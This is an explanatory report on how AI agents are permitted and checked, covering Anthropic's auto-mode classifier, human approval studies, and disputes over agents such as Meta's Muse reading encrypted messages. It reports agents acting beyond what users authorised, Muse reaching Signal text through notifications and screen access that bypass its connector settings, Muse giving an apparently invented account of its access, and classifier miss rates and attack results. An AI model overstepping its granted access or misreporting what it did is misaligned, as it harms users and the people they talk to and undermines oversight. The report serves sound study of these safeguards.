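More than twenty default rules describe what to block, such as irreversible deletion, sending internal data outside, disabling logs, and using credentials the agent happened to find. The classifier also checks whether the user authorised the action, and an action isn't authorised just because it is related to the user's goal. A request to "clean up old branches", for example, doesn't authorise the agent to delete branches on a shared server. By August 2026, Anthropic had added "hard denies" for actions such as sending secrets outside. To carry out one of these, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

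After a refusal, the agent receives the reason and can try a safer approach. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the decision goes back to the user. If the agent is running without an interface for asking the user, Claude Code ends the process.

In the dinner errand, the classifier could block a calendar event with an outside guest, because the user never mentioned one. It couldn't check whether the date was right, because it doesn't receive Maya's message. If the agent used the built-in file tool to read the user's messages, that call wouldn't reach the classifier. Auto mode therefore puts tighter limits on what an agent changes or sends than on what it reads.

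Anthropic measured the full classifier's errors on three sets of actions:

| Actions tested | Number | Error | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's employees | 10,000 | Blocked a harmless call | 0.4% |
| Real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised | 52 | Allowed a dangerous action | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to send data out | 1,000 | Allowed a dangerous action | 5.7% |

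The 17% miss rate is the most relevant figure for everyday risk, but it comes from only 52 cases, so the 95% interval runs from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly counted the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic describes auto mode as a substantial improvement on having no checks, but arguably worse for someone who reviews every action carefully.

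Later tests used artificial attacks. Anthropic strengthened the classifier after Apollo Research, an AI safety company, supplied examples of successful attacks, and the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. In a separate evaluation by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded against newer Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against the same models without auto mode, so this result mostly reflects the models' own resistance.

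### A test of people and the classifier

Few users review every action carefully, so Anthropic also compared auto mode with what people approve. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did not run anything dangerous.

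The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89.0%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only six that auto mode allowed. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but fatigue can't explain most of the failures, because the testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even near the start.

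The experiment is stronger evidence than a survey because it measured what people did instead of what they said they would do. But the testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had less to lose than a developer with real files. The dangerous command replaced an unrelated request, whereas an overeager agent's action usually has some connection to the task. That connection misled the classifier in the set of 52 real actions. The comparison also doesn't count harmless commands that either side would have refused.

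### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic then looked for harm in real use by examining sessions from May to June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged, only from accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm and separately graded how explicitly the user had requested the action. A score of 7 meant damage to a live system, such as deleting rows from a production database.

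At a severity of 7 or more, 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic found this gap at every severity level it tested.

Anthropic doesn't report assigning sessions to the two modes at random. Auto mode was optional at the time, so the people who chose it may have been more experienced or used it for different work. The safety systems may also have flagged auto mode sessions in which the agent attempted something dangerous and the classifier stopped it. Those sessions would add to the total without adding any harm, which would lower auto mode's percentage. Other differences could raise it, since agents in auto mode can run for longer and have more opportunities to cause damage.

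The percentages apply only to flagged sessions, so they don't mean that 6.3% of all manually approved sessions cause serious harm. The post gives no session counts, so readers can't judge how much of the difference might be due to chance. The result makes it less likely that auto mode is much more dangerous than ordinary use of prompts, but it doesn't show that switching to auto mode would cut a given user's risk by more than half.

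Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans in August 2026. In October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps, whose users are less likely to be programmers. However, the published data covers only Claude Code.

### Fewer prompts inside a sandbox

Commands that run inside a sandbox need fewer permission prompts because the sandbox already limits what they can reach. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing reduced these prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. The remaining prompts typically appeared when the agent tried to reach something outside the sandbox.

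The post gives no sample size, and Anthropic's engineers may not be typical users. The figure measures only interruptions, so it doesn't show whether developers read the remaining prompts more carefully or whether less damage occurred.

Anthropic found that experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt the agent more often while it works. This may be a sensible use of attention, though it depends on users noticing a mistake before it causes harm.

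### What developers say about their approvals

Independent surveys also suggest that many developers don't check permission requests closely. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115, of whom 107 answered the permission questions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default; respondents could report more than one habit. A third said they had become less careful over time, but 77% said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely than others.

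Of the 107, 62% also said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 59% ruled out access to email and other personal information. Taken literally, the second limit would prevent an agent from doing the dinner errand.

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers how often they approved each of seven kinds of action without close review. Of these developers, 64% said they often did so for at least one kind. The share who said they often did so was lowest for reading secrets and other sensitive files (21%) and highest for using the internet, outside services or connected tools (36%).

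Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers who were aware of a security incident or a worrying practice were more likely to often approve actions without close review (70%, compared with 43% of the others). This association remained after adjustment for how often and how long people had used agents, which might have explained it because heavy users hear about more incidents and see more prompts.

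Only 20% of the developers said they logged or audited agents' actions. A developer who approves a command without reading it and keeps no log may have no way to find out later what it did.

Both surveys recruited volunteers, partly through social media, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general. They also rely on self-reported habits. In Anthropic's experiment, 13.6% of testers stopped a dangerous command, which suggests that some people who say they read carefully overestimate how much they would catch.

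### What other users allow

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people who work outside software to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the assigned tasks, and seven were overreach, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass nobody had requested.

In one group, participants approved or refused every action. In the second, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. In the third, participants first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

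| Design | Participants | Overreach blocked | Average prompts | Average time spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 34 | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| Model refers some actions | 44 | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| Rules set by the participant | 35 | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

The participants' own rules gave the weakest protection, mainly because they chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. As a result, they were prompted about most of the overreach, and they approved two-thirds of those prompts. In 56 cases, a participant set a rule to "ask" after saying that the assistant should never take that action. When prompted, they approved the action in 24 of those cases.

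In the second group, the model referred all seven overreach actions to the participants and spared them eight harmless prompts, yet they still approved 46% of the overreach. This shows that selecting prompts accurately isn't enough if the person can't see that a request goes beyond the task, or doesn't mind that it does. Fewer prompts may help more in real use, because a short simulation can't produce the fatigue of a working week.

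Yan assigned the first participants at random but later recruited more people only for the group that set rules. An analysis of the original participants gave a similar result. No real money or data was at stake, and some of the overreach was mild. For example, 88% of the first group allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm the flight. Approving such an action may be a reasonable change of mind rather than a mistake.

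People also grant too much access because they misunderstand what a task needs. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave 205 people in the US hypothetical requests from a personal assistant, some of which included data that the task didn't need. Participants agreed to share this unneeded data 78.2% of the time when they believed it was necessary, and about 38% of the time when they recognised that it wasn't.

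The researchers also trained a system that predicted each person's choices with 85.1% accuracy. Such a system could remove many prompts, but predicting that someone would allow a request doesn't show that they should allow it. If people approve requests because they are tired or mistaken, the system may learn to repeat those errors. Salerno and colleagues similarly warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference.

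### Surveys of organisations

Illumio, a company that sells software for containing breaches, published a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in ten markets. According to the survey, 70% of organisations let agents act without human sign-off, and only 49% can audit every action. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) and *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls* (Lagonsin, 2026) reported these figures in October 2026.

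The 70% said something narrower than the headline, that AI now handles some decisions and actions that they would have wanted a person to approve a year earlier. An organisation could say this even if it had removed only one approval step. Only about three in ten would let an agent run a security investigation or change a production environment without anyone checking its work.

The audit figure also depends on how the question is worded. 84% of respondents said they had visibility into how AI systems access data and systems, but 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. Even the second figure measures what respondents believe, so an organisation with a flaw like the one in Copilot's audit log could answer yes in good faith while its records were incomplete.

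Other surveys show more caution about delegation. Darktrace, which sells AI security products, surveyed security teams and found that 70% let AI act only with human approval and 14% let it take some actions independently. *Companies want autonomous IT operations but hesitate to let AI act alone* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 77% of companies hesitate to let AI act without approval. These results can all be true, because a company may delegate routine decisions and still require approval for others.

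Surveys of incidents vary even more. AAP carries the results of an Economist Enterprise study supported by Rubrik, a data-security company. TechInformed describes *Agents Without Guardrails*, which the research firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA) prepared for Cequence, a company that sells security for applications and agents.

| Survey | Respondents | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
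| Economist Enterprise, for Rubrik | More than 800 business decision-makers already using agents | A disruptive incident related to agents | 98% |
| Illumio | 1,100 IT and security decision-makers | An AI-related security issue or warning sign in the past year | 76% |
| EMA, for Cequence | 202 IT and security decision-makers at large organisations using or considering agents | An agent acting outside its intended scope or authorised access | 65% |
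| EMA, for Cequence | The same 202 | Such an action with a measurable effect on the organisation | 29% |

The 29% figure comes closest to measuring harm and is less than a third of the highest figure. The definitions and respondents differ too much for an average to be meaningful. All three sponsors sell products that address the problem they describe, so they have a reason to prefer broad definitions.

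Contradictions within a survey are more informative, because the same people answered both questions. Cequence reports that 94% of leaders in the EMA survey were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% gave agents least-privilege access. In Illumio's survey, most respondents agreed that limiting what AI can access matters more than predicting every threat, but only a quarter named explicitly defining what an agent may do as one of their two main controls, the lowest share for any control. Illumio's Raghu Nandakumara says this is because it is hard to define what a new agent should be allowed to do, and nobody wants to disrupt a useful workflow.

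### Which actions should need approval

People have good reason to keep approving consequential actions, because they know what they want. In the cases it missed, the classifier usually recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed, which the user could have clarified. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

However, a person's knowledge helps only if the prompt leads them to use it. Fewer prompts should save attention, but Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands before much fatigue could build up, so the prompts themselves also need to change. Wu, Wermke and colleagues found that developers who inspected the exact changes to the code were less likely to approve destructive commands and access to secrets without close review. This is only an association, but it fits the idea that people judge better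 when they have something concrete to check. Yan's participants, who read plain descriptions of effects, refused far more overreach than Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands, but the people, tasks and risks were too different for this comparison to test whether describing effects improves decisions.

Some decisions don't need a prompt. In Yan's simulation, a "never" rule for private information would have blocked all the overreach in that category without blocking any necessary action, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose it. That rule would stop the dinner errand, though, because the errand depends on a private message. Yan suggests narrower rules, such as allowing messages to one recipient but asking before messaging anyone new, and a short countdown for reversible actions so that the user can cancel them. If the dinner errand started with permission only to read Maya's recent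 messages and create an event without guests, the harness would need to ask only if the assistant tried to invite someone. The prompt could then show the person's name and everything the invitation would reveal.

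## Case reports on app privacy controls and agents with system access

Users control what an agent can do through permissions and approval prompts, while applications provide their own privacy controls, such as encryption and disappearing messages. Most of these app controls predate assistants that can read a screen. A series of disputes since May 2025 has shown how well they work when another program on the device can read whatever the user can.

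### Signal and Microsoft Recall

Signal is a messaging application with end-to-end encryption, so only the devices in a conversation can read the messages. Recall is a Windows feature that takes a screenshot every few seconds and stores the images in a searchable database, so users can find things they saw earlier. Microsoft announced it in May 2024, withdrew it after an outcry over security, and brought back a revised version by May 2025.

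Recall could capture a Signal conversation like anything else on the screen. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because Signal has to decrypt a message to display it. If the participants have set messages to disappear after a chosen time, the screenshot can stay in Recall's database after Signal deletes the originals.

Signal keeps conversations out of Windows Recall by using a feature meant for films. As jlund explains in *By Default, Signal Doesn't Recall* (2025), a program can flag its window as protected content, and Windows then leaves the contents out of every screenshot, though the user can still see them. Signal began setting this flag by default on Windows 11 in May 2025, under the name "Screen security".

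Because Windows enforces the flag, it is a hard boundary, but it blocks both Recall and a user who wants a screenshot of a threatening message to show the police. Screen readers and magnifiers may also stop working properly, so the protection may burden people with impaired vision most. Signal lets users turn the setting off after a warning. The setting applies to only one computer, so if the user turns it off, Recall can capture Maya's messages there, whatever Maya has chosen on her own devices.

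Microsoft had already responded to the first protests by making Recall optional, encrypting the stored images, requiring users to confirm their identity before searching them, and letting users exclude applications and websites. Most of these changes protect the database from other people and programs. Signal objected to the capture itself and to the lack of a setting that let developers exclude their own applications. According to jlund, Recall already excluded browsers' private windows by default, so Microsoft accepted that some content should be excluded.

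### Signal's argument about system-level agents

Nolan (2025), in *Signal’s president warns AI agents are an existential threat to secure messaging*, reported a general warning about AI agents from Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker. In *Signal is Serious About Protecting Your Privacy*, Whittaker (2026) applied it to phones, where Google's Gemini and Apple's Siri can now read the screen to answer a user's request. When they do, they capture any Signal messages on display and may send them to a database on the device or to a remote server. Experts can inspect Signal's code and verify its encryption, but those checks don't cover what another program does with the text once Signal displays it.

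Whittaker is right that encryption can't protect a message from the system that displays it. That was also true before AI, since an operating system could always read the screen, but the companies behind the main operating systems now supply features that read it as part of ordinary use. The size of the threat depends on how much these features capture and where they send it. Signal doesn't fully know this, because the companies publish so little documentation that its developers spent months investigating Android and iOS themselves.

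In November 2026, Signal began blocking screenshots by default on iOS 27, and on Android when it detects an AI assistant trying to capture the screen. Klosowski (2026) calls this a useful new barrier in *Signal Moves to Block AI Agents*, a post from the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation. Whittaker calls it incomplete because an agent could still retrieve messages from files on the device. Signal hasn't been able to offer the same protection on the Mac because, it says, the available tools would damage the application too much.

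Whittaker wants accurate documentation and a simple way for developers to exclude their applications from AI access through the screen, files, notifications and programming interfaces, without the side effects of screenshot blocking. Confidential computing processes data in hardware designed to keep out even its operator, but she doesn't consider it a full substitute because the provider still decides how far the privacy guarantee extends. *Signal blocks screenshots by Apple, Google operating systems* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Microsoft and Google declined to comment on Signal's criticism.

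### ChatGPT's Messages plugin

In August 2026, OpenAI released a plugin that lets ChatGPT search Apple's Messages on a Mac, summarise conversations, draft replies and send them. The plugin covers ordinary text messages as well as iMessage, Apple's end-to-end encrypted service. A user could ask ChatGPT to find the date agreed with Maya, which is part of the dinner errand.

Sataua (2026), in *ChatGPT can now search years of your texts*, reports that the plugin uses existing Mac permissions, not an interface that Apple built for this purpose. The user has to approve three:

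- AppleScript, which lets one program send commands to another.
- Accessibility, which Apple's *App privacy access settings* describes as letting an application run scripts and system commands to control the Mac.
- Full Disk Access, which opens all the files on the Mac, including data from Mail, Messages and Safari, backups, and some administrative settings for every user of the machine.

These permissions are much broader than the plugin's stated purpose. OpenAI says that ChatGPT reads messages only when a request calls for them, that it doesn't build an index of the message history, and that conversations with ChatGPT stay on the Mac unless the user chooses to store them in the cloud. These are limits on ChatGPT's behavior, but the operating system enforces only the permissions, which would allow a program to copy every message.

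Even with local storage, the relevant messages have to be sent to OpenAI's servers if a model there writes the answer. If the user stores the ChatGPT conversation in the cloud, OpenAI's data retention rules apply to any message text in it, and that text may contribute to ChatGPT's saved memories of the user.

The security expert Paul Walsh compared the plugin to spyware. Dave Richardson of Lookout, a mobile security company, thought the word was a little too strong, because spyware works without permission and this feature is off until the user enables it. He still saw a significant risk, because giving a third party access to the messages removes much of the benefit of encrypting them.

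### Did Muse read a journalist's messages without consent?

Meta launched Muse, a consumer agent, in September 2026. Later that month Jason Aten, a columnist for *Inc.*, wrote that Muse had read private messages on a Mac without permission. Meta denied it.

macOS protects the Messages database, and a program can open it only with Full Disk Access. In *Muse privacy and trust*, the independent developer Manton Reece (2026) describes adding code to his own Mac application to read the database, but macOS blocked it. He also tried to have his application control Terminal, which might already have Full Disk Access, but macOS prompted the user for approval. The developer Jeff Johnson recorded Muse's set-up on a virtual Mac and found that Muse could open the relevant settings page but couldn't turn on Full Disk Access itself.

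According to IT之家's *Meta否认AI智能体Muse未经许可读取用户私信* (2026), Meta spokesman Andy Stone said users must turn on both Full Disk Access and Muse's Messages connector before Muse can read their private messages. David Singleton, an executive at Meta's AI laboratory, said that the connector's options are unavailable while Full Disk Access is off, and that a bug in Muse couldn't bypass the operating system's protection.

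What happened on Aten's Mac is less clear. Aten said that Full Disk Access was off when Muse read the messages, and that the connector was on afterwards even though Aten had explicitly refused to connect Messages. Heer (2026), in *Apple Says It Will Further Lock Down MacOS*, reads a follow-up article as suggesting that Aten had turned Full Disk Access on and then off again, though Aten didn't say so directly. Johnson concluded that if Muse uploaded the database, Aten must have granted access at some point.

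The technical evidence supports Johnson's claim about the database, but it doesn't show that Aten understood the permission or knew it was on. Turning the permission off also wouldn't remove anything a program had already copied, so Muse could have had message text while the setting showed no access. Nobody has shown that this happened, but it would fit both sides' descriptions and wouldn't require a flaw in macOS.

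Muse's explanation to Aten was that it had read the messages through notifications, which Reece considers a hallucination (something the model made up). A macOS record of when the user changed the permission and when Muse opened the database could have settled the main dispute, but neither side published one.

### The Reuters tests

The argument about Full Disk Access concerned only the stored file. *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (Paul, 2026), a Reuters investigation from November, described other ways Muse could reach messages. A Meta employee reported that Muse had unexpectedly reminded her to answer a Signal message from her sister, though she didn't recall giving it access to other applications. A colleague replied that Muse had permission to read Android notifications by default.

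Reuters worked with staff at Signal and the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, to test whether Muse could read Signal messages when asked. On Android, it took the text from notifications. On a Mac, it used accessibility functions and screenshots. Both methods bypassed Meta's Connector, the tool users have for choosing which applications Muse may use. The same requests failed on an iPhone, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the investigation, *Reuters Tests Show Muse Accessing Signal Text Through Device Permissions* (2026).

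Meta called the examples isolated incidents and said that Muse can reach other applications only through permissions that users explicitly grant. Even if that is true, users can misunderstand what they have allowed. Someone who grants access to notifications may not realise that this includes the text of encrypted messages. Users who see that a connector is off may also assume that Muse can't read Signal, although a different permission lets it do so.

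These tests also limit what the earlier experiments by Reece and Johnson can show. A Mac can block an agent's access to the message database while the agent reads the same messages from the screen. Screen reading wouldn't explain the upload of the whole database that Aten alleged, but it does mean that having Full Disk Access off doesn't prove Muse could not read any messages.

Meta says it runs each user's agent in a separate virtual machine in the cloud. This can help isolate users' agents from each other, but it doesn't restrict what a user's phone and laptop send to that machine.

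Muse also has a separate permission checker called Sentinel. Like other checkers, it can check only the requests that reach it, and a request to read notifications looks legitimate if the user has allowed notification access. To prevent what Reuters found, Sentinel would have to identify which application sent each notification and withhold any sent by an application the user hadn't connected. On the Mac, it would have to do the same for every window in a screenshot.

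### Apple's response

Apple issued a statement about the problem on 2 October, a few days after Aten's article. *Apple Is Going to Further Tighten the Screws on Full Disk Access* (Gruber, 2026) quotes it in full. Apple said that some developers were using Full Disk Access in ways that exposed files, mail, messages and browsing history without users fully understanding it. It added that communication apps could also compromise the privacy of the people their users were talking to. Apple promised controls that would require "very explicit user action" and said that the risks would grow as agents became more capable. It didn't name Muse or any other product.

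The first of these controls appeared in November, in the second beta of macOS 27.3. *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3* (Tsai, 2026) reports that when a user adds a program to the Full Disk Access list, the default button now offers a choice of folders. To grant full access, the user has to click "Bypass System Protections", confirm each type of data separately, turn on the permission and enter a password. A red warning sign then stays beside the program in the settings.

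Apple also divided the Accessibility permission. Hackett (2026) explains in *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls* that in macOS 27.2 this single switch let a program read and send email, record the screen, monitor the keyboard and control any application. macOS 27.3 reserves Accessibility for assistive technology and creates a separate permission for programs that automate other applications. Users can limit that permission to chosen applications, for example by letting a program control Mail but not Messages. Apple told Reuters that the update restricts the accessibility route that Muse had used.

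Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* that the changes apply only to new requests, so an agent given Full Disk Access in September keeps it unless the user changes the setting. Users can also make a program ask each time it needs access, and a new indicator appears when one application controls another. Some early testers complained that they couldn't dismiss the indicator, even for window-management tools they had already approved.

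macOS 27 itself had strengthened the protection of stored data. Crosley, in *macOS 27 Denies Cross-Team Container Access Without Asking*, reports that when a program tries to open another developer's protected data, macOS now refuses by default instead of asking the user, who can change this in the settings. This removes a prompt that a tired user might approve, but the refusal can look like a missing file.

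macOS 27 also protects its own permission records from programs with Full Disk Access, according to a post that Tsai quotes in *Golden Gate Application Support Protection*. This addresses Anderson's requirement that the mechanism be tamper-proof. According to the same post, macOS now guards the data folders of some unsandboxed programs, such as Firefox. Apple chose these programs, so other developers can't assume that their users' data has the same protection.

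### What developers objected to

Many Mac developers agreed that Full Disk Access was too broad but disliked Apple's approach. In *Unspecified Full Disk Access Screw Tightening*, a response to the October statement, the developer Tsai (2026) points out that many programs besides backup software need the permission. Tsai's spam filter needs to read mail but not messages or browsing history, yet it couldn't request access to mail alone. Almost all of Tsai's applications use Full Disk Access, often because Apple provides no working interface for the specific data they need.

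The Eclectic Light Company's *Permissions, privacy and TCC* (2025) says that when a program can't open a protected folder, the simplest first fix is usually to add it to the Full Disk Access list. The article warns that this can leave many programs with access they don't need, and recommends reviewing the list periodically.

Tsai argues that this makes deception easier. Users get used to granting Full Disk Access to programs that shouldn't need it, and each program supplies its own instructions for doing so. Users can't check afterwards what the program did. If it asked for access in order to read mail and then copied something from a backup, the settings wouldn't show it.

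The November changes answer only some of these objections:

| Objection | macOS 27.3, second test version |
|---|---|
| The permission is all or nothing | Largely answered: users can choose folders or applications, though not individual conversations |
| Many legitimate programs need it | Partly answered: backup and assistive programs can apply to keep the old process, but others face the new steps |
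| A program can't request just the data it needs | Not answered: the user has to find and select the folders in the settings |
| Users can't see what a program read | Mostly unanswered: the indicator shows that one program is controlling another, not what it read |
| Apple's wording is unclear | Largely answered: the settings now state which kinds of program the permission is for |

*macOS 27.3’s Full Disk Access Changes Are Better Than I Feared* (Viticci, 2026) gives an experienced user's more favourable view. The missing request interface matters a good deal for agents, though, because a program still can't request access to a specific folder or check which folders the user has allowed. Granting access folder by folder is safer but therefore takes more work, and an agent's developer may find it easier to tell users to grant access to everything.

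Stronger warnings help people who would refuse a permission if they understood it. They help less when someone wants an agent to search their messages and the only way to allow that also exposes much more. Gruber thinks that most of the roughly 150 million Mac users are technically unsophisticated, and that many assume a Mac, like an iPhone, won't let them approve anything truly dangerous. On an iPhone, no permission lets another company's application read Apple's Mail or iMessage conversations. This protects users who accept every request, but it also prevents another company's assistant from finding Maya's message there.

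Apple's Siri doesn't face the same limit. Heer notes that users of macOS 27 have to exclude applications they don't want Siri to reach, while other companies' agents have to ask for access. He doesn't think Apple tightened Full Disk Access to protect Siri, but he worries that platform owners could use privacy arguments to restrict competitors. The privacy and competition concerns can both be valid. A narrow permission that any agent could request would protect users better than the old one without giving Siri the same advantage.

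### The Doubao phone assistant

A dispute in China raised the question of what happens when a phone's maker allows an agent but applications refuse it. In December 2025, ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, released a preview of its Doubao assistant on a ZTE phone. The assistant could read the screen and operate other companies' applications by tapping and typing, using a system permission that ordinary Android applications can't obtain.

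Within days, some users found that WeChat, the main messaging application in China, had logged them out or warned them of unusual activity. People at Tencent, which owns WeChat, attributed this to existing security checks, not to a new measure against Doubao. ByteDance turned off the assistant's ability to operate WeChat. Some shopping, payment and banking applications also restricted the assistant, and ByteDance then limited its use in financial applications, some games and tasks that earn users rewards.

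Signal's flag hides content from an assistant but doesn't stop it from clicking. The Chinese applications could restrict both reading and acting, because their companies control the accounts and can end a session that looks automated. Users may then lose access to an account after asking for something harmless. The companies also have commercial reasons to block assistants, because an assistant that compares prices across shops may skip advertisements and take customers elsewhere. ByteDance, meanwhile, gains if people start their shopping in its assistant.

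Neither the user's consent nor the phone maker's permission settles whether an application should have to accept an agent. The same problem has appeared outside China. Paul reports that some banks and retailers there now block agents. The developer opt-out that Signal wants would protect private conversations, but a shop could also use it to block a price-comparison assistant. A rule that let any application hide content from agents, but not refuse actions the user had approved, would better separate these two cases, though a bank could reasonably object to it.

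### How the controls compare

A declared app interface is a list of actions and data that an application offers to assistants. For example, a messaging application could offer a search limited to one contact and check each request itself. The table compares declared interfaces with the other controls on each access path. Notifications have their own column because Muse used them to reach Signal messages.

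| Control | Application interface | Screen | Notifications | Shell command | Stored file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end encryption | No protection once the application supplies readable text | No protection for text on display | No protection if the notification includes the text | No protection if the command can reach readable text | Helps only if the application also encrypts its database and the agent can't get the key |
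| Disappearing messages | Limits a search to messages that still exist | Limits what can appear, but not how long a screenshot lasts | A copied notification can outlast the message | Limits later searches, but not copies already made | Removes old messages, but not backups or other copies |
| Screenshot blocking | No effect | Blocks screenshots, but may not stop a program that reads text through accessibility functions | No effect | Blocks commands that take screenshots | No effect |
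| Declared app interface | Can limit access to particular messages and actions | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| System permissions | Can stop one program from controlling another | Can refuse screen recording and accessibility | Can refuse notification access | Can apply to the command as well as the program | Can refuse whole folders, but not single conversations |

End-to-end encryption does little in this table because it isn't designed to protect messages from the recipient's own device. It still stops the network and the messaging service from reading them, even if an agent on one laptop can. Disappearing messages are useful because an agent that gains access today can't read what the application deleted last month, unless someone kept a copy.

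A declared interface comes closest to what the dinner errand needs because it could return only Maya's recent messages, which neither a folder permission nor a screenshot can do. But it restricts an agent only if the system blocks its other ways of reaching the data. Apple's new choice of applications and folders could do that on the Mac, as long as users don't also grant the broader permission.

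### The other people in the conversation

A user who connects an agent to their messages also exposes what other people wrote. Those people don't receive a notice, and they can't tell from their own devices whether an assistant has read their side of the conversation. Sataua reports that the privacy company Proton raised this concern about people who never use ChatGPT. Apple's October statement also mentions it.

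Even without agents, Maya has always had to trust her friend, who could forward a message or take a screenshot. Heer also notes that, by default, iCloud backups include a user's Messages history in a form that Apple can decrypt. Even if Maya turns on stronger encryption for her own backups, her friend may not, and Apple could then decrypt their conversation from the friend's backup.

A user who forwards a message decides to share that message, but a single permission can let an agent search years of conversations, including messages the user has forgotten. Walsh also argues that storing the text with another company creates another place where hackers, employees or the authorities might obtain it. Asking every correspondent for consent just to arrange a dinner would be absurd, and Maya would probably expect her friend to put the date in a calendar somehow. She has much less reason to expect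 that arranging the dinner would give a company's software access to everything she has written to her friend since they met.

The same controls often help both the user and Maya, such as searching only recent messages, keeping the text out of long-term memory and deleting it from the session record. Their interests differ over screenshot blocking, which inconveniences the user while Maya gets much of the benefit. That is a good argument for Signal's choice to turn the block on by default, though users who depend on screen readers have a strong reason to turn it off.

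### What the reports say about frequency

Reuters reviewed more than two dozen internal posts about unwanted actions by Muse, which had over 10 million downloads. Dividing the number of posts by the number of downloads would not give a meaningful incident rate, because the posts came from Meta employees, many were in a group set up for reporting problems, and an employee may have posted about one incident but not others.

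It's also unclear how many of the posts describe real access to private data. In one, Muse gave an employee two bank balances that weren't his. They could have belonged to another user, or Muse could have invented them. Meta said many of the apparent mix-ups were hallucinations, and Reuters couldn't establish which explanation was right.

The Reuters tests have a different limit. Testers asked Muse to read Signal messages, so the results show that it could do so on those devices at that time, but not how often it reads messages without being asked. The employee's case suggests that it sometimes does, but she knew to complain only because Muse sent her a reminder. Reported cases may therefore miss most unwanted reading, and nobody can estimate how much from the complaints alone.

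Lookout's research covers far more software. Its analysis of over 420 million Android and iOS applications found that AI-related applications had gained permissions and capabilities over the past year, Sataua reports. The analysis measured what data applications could access, not what they read. To measure unwanted reading, researchers would need records from a broad sample of users showing which program opened which data and what each user had asked for. Apple and Google are in the best position to record the access, but they would have to avoid creating another copy of the messages.
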